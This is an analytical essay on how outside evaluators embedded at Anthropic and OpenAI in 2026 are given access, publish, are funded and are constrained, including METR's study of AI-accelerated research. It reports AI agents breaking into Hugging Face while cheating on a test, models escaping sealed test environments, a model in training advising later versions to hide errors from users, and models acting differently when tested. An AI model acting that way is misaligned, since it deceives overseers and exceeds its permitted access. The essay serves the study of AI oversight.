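The evaluators who moved into AI companies in 2026 mostly work for small nonprofits. Unlike nuclear inspectors and bank examiners, who work for government agencies that can punish the organisations they inspect, they get their access and powers from agreements with the companies. The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI differ a good deal.

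### The case for moving inside

Outside evaluators used to work mainly on models that were nearly ready for release, giving them questions or tasks and analysing their responses. Some had less than a week, while others had more than 20 working days. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as informal pilots and says METR did not yet have formal commitments on access. As late as November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* defined third-party assessments as evaluations of models that confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence about them.

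Testing a model just before release is too late to catch problems that start earlier, as METR argued in a January 2025 post on why models can be dangerous before the public uses them. Two incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026 support this argument. OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

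Training can also go wrong in ways that are hard to trace afterwards. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, had begun to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users. An evaluator given only the finished model might notice that it hides errors, but would struggle to find out which part of training encouraged this.

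Another reason to embed evaluators is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, warns that a model capable of deception could behave well whenever it detects a test and differently once people are using it, and concludes that evaluators need deeper access. Training records and logs of everyday use inside the company help because the model produced them while doing other work.

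The developer could examine these records itself, and Apollo Research concedes that developers know their own training runs better than any outsider could. But it argues that detecting scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers don't share, takes different skills from building models. Those skills give no company a competitive advantage, so one outside group can develop them and use them at several companies. This requires outside assessment of training to become normal practice across the industry.

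### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called on AI companies to slow down. It proposed that every leading company admit embedded evaluators, that companies agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that governments coordinate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei promised them "permanent, employee-level access" so they could check whether the company followed its own safety measures, report on incidents, and assess models during training.

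Altman replied the same day that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea and OpenAI would do the same. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026) reproduces both men's posts. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later, according to Reuters.

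Evaluators answered within a week with a public letter that set minimum conditions, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported. More than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed it. They ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

The same month, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

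On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is one page long and voluntary, and it does not specify how reviews should work. A company could keep this promise by hiring an auditor who visits once a year, so the accord commits companies to much less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

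### Three tiers at Anthropic

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October, along with a plan for three tiers of evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
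| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report. This is a retrospective audit, since Anthropic finished the chapter before the review began. The company told Reuters it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. It has also said it would consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights afterwards.

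A trial period makes sense for access, because an inexperienced evaluator might leak something sensitive by accident. It is harder to justify for conclusions, because an evaluator who hopes for promotion to a higher tier has a reason to avoid annoying the company that decides on promotions.

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

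The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the technical design of a model), according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. These three subjects are also among the grounds on which Anthropic can require METR to remove something from a report. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, and METR needs no prior approval to publish.

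Suppose METR reports that a change in a model's design has made its behaviour harder to monitor, and Anthropic removes the technical details. METR can still publish the conclusion and say what kind of information Anthropic removed and that it considers the removal unjustified. Readers then know that details are missing and that the two sides disagree about the removal, but they can't judge who is right.

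The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and the limits of access. It has promised that its report will describe the limits of its work at Anthropic.

### Four assessments at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had signed agreements with four assessors. Each has its own subject, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported:

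| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to help with monitoring, debugging and alignment |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor for such behaviour |
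| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model receives rewards for some outputs and not others. METR can set its own priorities within the selected run. Its access includes intermediate versions of the model, records of its behaviour and the alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will publish some of its results, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

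Apollo's terms are public in the most detail. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, assessing four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

The team will see relevant code and data, and reinforcement learning records that show the model's available reasoning and the rewards it received. It can also question versions of the model from partway through training. This access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

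Apollo will write two reports, the first on training incentives and the second on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but an unfavourable finding is not sufficient grounds for removal. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Conversations with employees have stricter rules. OpenAI chooses the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

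Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. If the run is within the agreed scope, the researcher can check the reward records and publish any evidence she finds there, subject to redaction. If the run is outside the scope, she has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, she can report only that it declined.

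The rule has a sensible purpose, because engineers can be mistaken and a report shouldn't rest on gossip. But having to involve OpenAI could stop a worried engineer from approaching Apollo at all. It is also strange to require the company to confirm information that might embarrass it.

The two arrangements compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
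| Duration | Amodei promised permanent access | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about agreed models and periods |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages them to share information | OpenAI selects those who may talk |
| Publication | No veto, but redactions in narrow categories | Apollo's own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

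Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Her criticisms appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

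Six people may learn more in four months from four precise questions than from general permission to look around. But a narrow scope works best when both sides already know where the problems are. The examiners at JPMorgan had broad access and still didn't ask about the London Whale's trades until journalists had written about them. An Apollo researcher who sees signs of an unexpected problem in another model may have no right to investigate.

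The critics are right that Apollo's researchers don't have the employee-like access Altman pledged. They can message OpenAI staff and read their discussions only after those staff are put on an approved list, whereas an employee in a comparable role could do so without that step. The agreements do seem to satisfy the White House accord, which OpenAI cited in its announcement. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement left out Altman's pledge, and he worries that the company is retreating from it.

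### Trade secrets and editorial control

Before either company announced its terms, both had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters anonymously. They said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The terms each company later announced broadly fit its reply, but they don't show what either company had asked for in early October.

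The companies fear that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. The two sides discussed having company employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at the same time. An observer in the room would make private interviews impossible. The bar on working at two companies would do little harm if it applied to individuals, because METR could send different people to each company. If it applied to whole organisations, it would remove the advantage that Apollo claims for outsiders, that they can use the same expertise at several companies.

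The same information can be both a company secret and evidence of risk. For example, if a company found a cheaper way to train models that also made their reasoning harder to read, competitors would want to know the method, and an evaluator might need to describe it to explain the danger. Redacting the method could then also hide the reason for alarm.

Evaluators may also soften a report even when the company has no veto. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI redacted nonpublic information, and the evaluators edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company. They said that no other important evidence was removed and stood by their findings. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions. This resembles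 the bank examiner who softens her criticism so that information keeps coming, except that the evaluators told readers about the pressure.

### Accenture's other business and the question of who pays

Accenture sells services built on the models that Faculty is supposed to assess. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture in December 2025, with a dedicated Claude practice and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture professionals. In their letter, the evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess. Anthropic also pays Faculty directly for its evaluation work.

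Anthropic's defence is that the work is urgent and no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. It says the money should come from a common pool or from governments in the long term. It also says it has been discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, says evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports.

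Direct payment is perhaps a smaller problem than Accenture's consulting business with Anthropic. A fee for one evaluation is limited, but the consulting business could grow for years, and a harsh report might damage it. Faculty may still do honest, competent work, but outsiders will have trouble telling whether Anthropic earned a favourable report.

METR has stricter rules. It says it accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use a significant amount of free access to their models, which it discloses. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It still employs fewer than 50 people full time.

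Evaluators with independent funding still depend on AI companies for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A company that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the evaluators back. One case suggests that this need not happen. In May 2026 METR (2026) publicly concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR the fullest access of any evaluator. But Anthropic was under unusual public pressure by then, so the case may not be typical.

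### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, before it signed the four agreements, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident. He and Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account, and a spokesperson said the three had violated company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. The company said it remained committed to embedded assessors.

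These accounts don't necessarily contradict each other. An employee who gives an evaluator more than the company has approved may be both breaking a rule on sensitive information and helping the evaluation. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three shared and what they were allowed to share.

Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. His account is secondhand and he has a grievance, but the fear would be understandable even if OpenAI had acted properly. Employees who don't know exactly what they may tell an evaluator have good reason to say little. Those on OpenAI's approved list at least know they may talk, but the rest now have to go through the company.

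### Evidence before verification

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. The science is also immature. For example, companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

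Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, starting with hypotheses about a risk, testing them in different ways, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She expects three benefits. Companies could learn what their competitors do in enough detail to try it themselves, which they now find difficult to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, could help set standards. And everyone could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

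Apollo Research has defended nearly the opposite practice for some questions, in which a third party examines sensitive material and reports only its conclusion. It argues that this makes the developer's claim more credible without revealing secrets.

Which approach is better depends on the claim. If a company says that it never trained a model on a certain kind of data, an evaluator can search the records and answer yes or no. Readers need to trust only her honesty and thoroughness. But assessing the claim that training gave a model no incentive to subvert control, the first of the four that Apollo is assessing at OpenAI, requires difficult scientific judgment, and two honest experts could read the same records and disagree. On claims like that, Cotra has the stronger case, and OpenAI's right to redact the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions is a bigger problem.

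Cotra's approach also has drawbacks. Publishing the weaknesses of a monitoring system could help an attacker, and companies would resist giving away valuable methods. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's Hugging Face report explained its methods but omitted its prompts and code.

### The subjects of these assessments

None of these agreements provides for reviewing individual safety research results. Since 2025, METR has mostly published reviews of chapters in company risk reports, evaluations of individual models before release, and accounts of its attempts to defeat the systems that monitor agents. Some of its reviews cover the risks of automated research, but in these METR judges a company's overall argument about those risks, not whether a particular experiment was sound. At OpenAI, the four assessors examine models, training runs, tests and safeguards.

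Suppose Tarnbrook had evaluators on each set of terms. An evaluator with Apollo's terms would have no reason to open the sycophancy agent's practice conversations, because they are outside her four claims. An evaluator with METR's terms at Anthropic might be able to open them, but she would have to pick this fix out of everything the company was doing. Goodfire's assignment comes closest to concurrent review of research, because it includes monitoring training runs and the researchers can use its findings to improve safety. But Goodfire studies what happens inside a model, so it could miss that the practice conversations had copied the format of the test.

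### Stop authority and the law

The announced terms don't give any of these evaluators the authority to stop a company's work. If METR became alarmed about a training run at Anthropic, it could tell the staff and publish its concern, but the run would continue unless Anthropic stopped it. A resident nuclear inspector can't order a shutdown either, but her agency can, and METR has no agency with that power behind it.

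Publication can still lead others to act. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, including the one at Hugging Face. An evaluator's report could provide evidence for such a case, although a lawsuit is far too slow to stop a training run.

Amodei had asked for stronger powers before he promised embedded evaluators. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 essay, called for mandatory third-party tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government agency would have the power to block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which requires aircraft to pass technical inspections. This would be a check before release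 and would not in itself put anyone inside a company during research.

Legislators have so far shown more interest in licensing evaluators than in stationing them at companies. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July 2026, relies on "independent verification organisations". The policy nonprofit Fathom developed the idea and helped draft the bill. In Fathom's scheme, the government licenses these organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, says that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue could otherwise start "rubber-stamping" to stay in the companies' favour.

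In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws, one creating a framework for verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. Lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards similar measures. The Decoder groups Illinois's bill SB 315 with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency measures that Anthropic backed.

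Neither CNBC nor The Decoder reports that any of these measures requires a company to host resident reviewers. A licensed organisation could instead test a company against fixed criteria during periodic visits. METR's place inside Anthropic therefore depends on an agreement with the company, whereas federal regulation guarantees a nuclear inspector's place at the plant.

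## What the first assessments from inside AI companies established

METR staff had worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic before either company announced its embedded evaluators. At Anthropic, they measured how much AI speeds up the company's research. At OpenAI, one METR researcher and one from Redwood examined the system that monitors the company's agents. These assessments give some early evidence of what outsiders can learn from inside access and how much of it the public sees.

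### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The team was equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, that is about 28 person-weeks. The team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff, covering a wide range of subjects agreed in advance but excluding particularly sensitive ones.

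Anthropic also gave METR a great deal of data, which Mowshowitz lists in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The data included test scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of training methods over time, headcount, the computing power used in training, and spending on AI agents. METR saw internal staff surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

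Two Anthropic researchers met often with METR's team and spent a lot of time collecting data for it. METR therefore depended at least partly on the company for data, so it isn't clear that the team had the standing access of an embedded reviewer. Anthropic describes the study as separate from its embedded evaluators, and McCandlish said it began well before that programme, according to ETV Bharat.

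One member of the team had talked to Anthropic about a job and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The problem arose within eleven weeks, and bank supervisors have long faced the same one with examiners who might want to work for a bank.

### How much faster the models are improving

METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have since grown 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had made roughly as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

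A confidence interval of this kind allows for scatter in the scores, but not for the analyst's choice of method. When METR made other choices, such as leaving out certain models, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At the bottom of that range Anthropic has hardly sped up at all, though almost every version gave a figure of around two, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

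| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| METR's other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Toby Ord's reading of the scores | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

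METR suggests two explanations for why the figure is lower when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent speed-up is an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Ord, a philosopher, has a different objection. One of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. He calculates that without this jump, the scores have risen only 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the analysis that Anthropic didn't redact. He may well be right, but readers who accept his reply have to give more weight to the redacted evidence than to the scores they can see.

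The index is also limited to tasks that are easy to grade, so messier work may not have sped up as much. The pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the pace since then look faster by comparison. The index could instead understate the speedup. METR noted that AI's scores in mathematics have not risen much faster even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

METR's team disagreed on some points, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The team's overall judgment of "about twice as fast" applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR calls it highly uncertain.

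Inside access changed the estimate. METR's data included three models that Anthropic had not released, one of which finished training in September or October, after METR had started work. The document Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The unreleased models also make it much harder to argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace, a case that Mowshowitz points out could be made from the public models alone.

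One outsider, the economist Karthik Tadepalli, could still partly check METR's result using public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but came away convinced.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that it would have risen by a fifth without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

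The 80% figure is harder to check than the 1.9, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. The rest comes largely from Anthropic's staff. One researcher described finding promising directions only because people can give Claude ten ideas and see which work. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and does not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, though some saw signs that it soon could.

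In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows that the two numbers are at least compatible. She had not worked on the study or seen the redacted evidence. Her calculation attributes progress to more computing power for training and better methods. If better methods supplied a share *s* of the earlier growth, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast to double total growth. The result is 3 times as fast if *s* is a half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds, which matches Cotra's range.

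Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes their labour and computing power matter equally, so improving methods *a* times as fast takes *a*² times as much labour. She widens her range for the speed-up in methods to 2 to 3 times, which takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. She then raises the labour figure to perhaps 10, because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

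Cotra's result is close to the 12 in the polls, but this agreement only weakly supports METR's conclusion. The calculation assumes that AI has doubled the pace, and a different assumption about experiments would change the result a good deal. The calculation does answer the objection that a twelvefold gain for each researcher is absurd if the company as a whole moves only twice as fast.

### Two versions of one risk report

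METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public version acknowledged that AI made the company's research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not yet believe it was twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

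A factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models, sets an early-warning threshold there. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development by that point, and to have made its models harder to steal.

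In the private version, Anthropic was less certain that it was below the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

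In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the larger study, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR wrote that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

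A reader of the public version would not have guessed that Anthropic found it plausible that it had passed two. "Less than two" is an accurate description of 1.97, just as the score in the Tarnbrook agent's report was accurate, and Anthropic had some grounds for its wording because it believed its estimate was probably too high.

Anyone who reads a risk report carefully can find some of its faults. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February report for, among other things, the small sample in a staff survey and an argument that overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration. But readers could not have found the doubts that Anthropic left out of the public version in August. METR found them by comparing that version with a nonpublic one, which required only permission to read both. This is the clearest benefit of inside access in METR's work so far.

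The public learned of the discrepancy 83 days after Anthropic published the report, and by then Anthropic's position had changed. In a filing for its planned stock-market listing, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it has crossed the threshold, and that it has announced no response beyond evaluating the implications. METR's findings may have hastened the change, but Anthropic had the same data and might have reached that conclusion anyway.

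### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it could list what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts.

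Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." McCandlish added that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The concern is reasonable for a training method that a competitor could copy. It also applies to some extent to the section on bottlenecks, because a competitor could save time by learning what does not hold Anthropic back. But Anthropic alone decided what was dangerous to reveal, and the same redactions protected its commercial position, so readers can't tell the two motives apart.

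METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. For instance, METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Another group of experts might have reached a different view, and outsiders can't check this without the redacted evidence.

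Many people believed METR anyway. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, said he had been seriously wrong. People have reason to trust METR because it does not depend on Anthropic's money and is willing to publish a verdict the company might dislike. An evaluator without that reputation could have done equally careful work and persuaded few people. Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena the full report, which would at least let someone other than Anthropic and METR examine the evidence.

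Redactions had removed much less from METR's earlier assessments. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, but removed nothing. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

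The study for which METR says it had unprecedented access was also the most heavily redacted. This is probably because a reviewer who sees more secrets has more that she can't publish, and because data on the speed of research are more useful to competitors than data on misalignment. If so, wider access will increase what evaluators know faster than what the public knows, unless the right to redact becomes narrower.

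In October, Anthropic agreed to narrower redaction terms for METR's embedded team. Estimates of algorithmic progress don't clearly fall into any category it can redact under those terms, so the public might now learn more from the same study, depending on how broadly Anthropic interprets "model architecture".

Anthropic also controlled part of the study's scope. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but the owner of a nuclear plant can't withdraw a subject from inspection like this. Losing the check matters for safety research because it would have tested how much of the company's effort goes into that research. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise the redactions could affect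 its future access to companies.

### A supervised pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test a form of embedded evaluation. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. CNA reported that OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and that the computers it issued them never left the building. The evaluators described their access as deep, but it was less than an employee's, because an ordinary employee would not work under such supervision.

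The assessors found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor and restrict its internal agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report on them, and a broad summary was published in October, more than two months after the visit ended.

The gap between the two reports is easier to defend at OpenAI than at Anthropic. A full account of the weaknesses could help someone exploit them, and might reach an agent that OpenAI was trying to monitor. The evaluators had also agreed in advance to publish only a summary. But OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary too, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose any redactions, so readers couldn't know whether anything important was missing. At Anthropic, readers could at least learn that most of the best evidence was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

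The pilot was partly an audit, because the researchers assessed the monitoring system as it existed on and before 21 July. But OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked, and later said their findings had helped strengthen its safeguards during the expansion. If so, the pilot allowed early correction, one of the main benefits of concurrent review.

OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness affecting its safeguards in production, but neither had verified the fixes. A resident nuclear inspector would return to check whether a repair had worked, but these researchers had left. Patches to security systems sometimes fail or create new weaknesses, so a short second visit to test the fixes might have been more useful than some of the 61-page report.

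### The inquiry after the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face in a separate six-day inquiry at OpenAI. METR published the results on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The inquiry was a retrospective audit because the attack had ended before the evaluators began.

Good logs can preserve all three subjects in the title. Later investigators can read a log in any order and return to an early message once they know what it led to. Someone watching the attack live would have seen many agents at once, with no way to know which mattered. The audit was therefore probably the better way to work out how the agents had cooperated.

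Logs are less useful for learning what the people involved were thinking, and nothing that the investigators found could undo the break-in.

It is uncertain whether a reviewer present in July would have changed anything. She would have had to be watching that particular cybersecurity test among all of OpenAI's other work, and to realise that the agents were attacking a real company even though the test required them to attack computers. She would then have had to reach someone with the authority to stop the test, possibly at night. If she had relied on OpenAI's monitoring to alert her, its weaknesses would also have affected her review, including those that METR and Redwood found in the pilot.

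She might have had a better chance before the test began. A reviewer who sat with the engineers during setup could have asked which outside systems the agents would be able to reach, and how anyone would know if they tried. Asking takes a minute and requires no special access to the agents' reasoning. The engineers may already have asked the same question and accepted a wrong answer, in which case she would have helped only by insisting on a check.

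## How much automated research a human team can cover

A reviewer can only ask questions about work she has time to look at. METR's embedded team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI each have six people, while the agents at both companies can work around the clock. Whether six people are enough depends on how much work arrives, how long each piece takes to check and how the team chooses what to read.

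### When the backlog grows

Suppose λ results arrive each week, and each of *c* reviewers can check μ results a week. The team can then check *c*μ results a week. If λ is larger than *c*μ, the backlog grows by λ − *c*μ results every week.

In an invented case, Tarnbrook's agents produce 300 results a week, and its six reviewers can each check five a week. If they read everything in order of arrival, the backlog grows each week by 270 results, which would take them nine weeks to read. A result that arrives after a month waits about 36 weeks. In the earlier invented model, concurrent review lost its advantage over a gate at 56 days. Here, the wait would pass 56 days within the first week.

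Delays can be long even when the team has enough capacity on average, because work arrives in bursts and some results take longer to check than others. In the simplest standard model of a queue, a single reviewer who can check μ results a week, when λ arrive, finishes each one an average of 1/(μ − λ) weeks after it arrives. If she can check five a week, the average is one week when four arrive, two weeks when 4.5 arrive, and ten weeks when 4.9 arrive. A team that wants to catch errors within days therefore needs some spare capacity.

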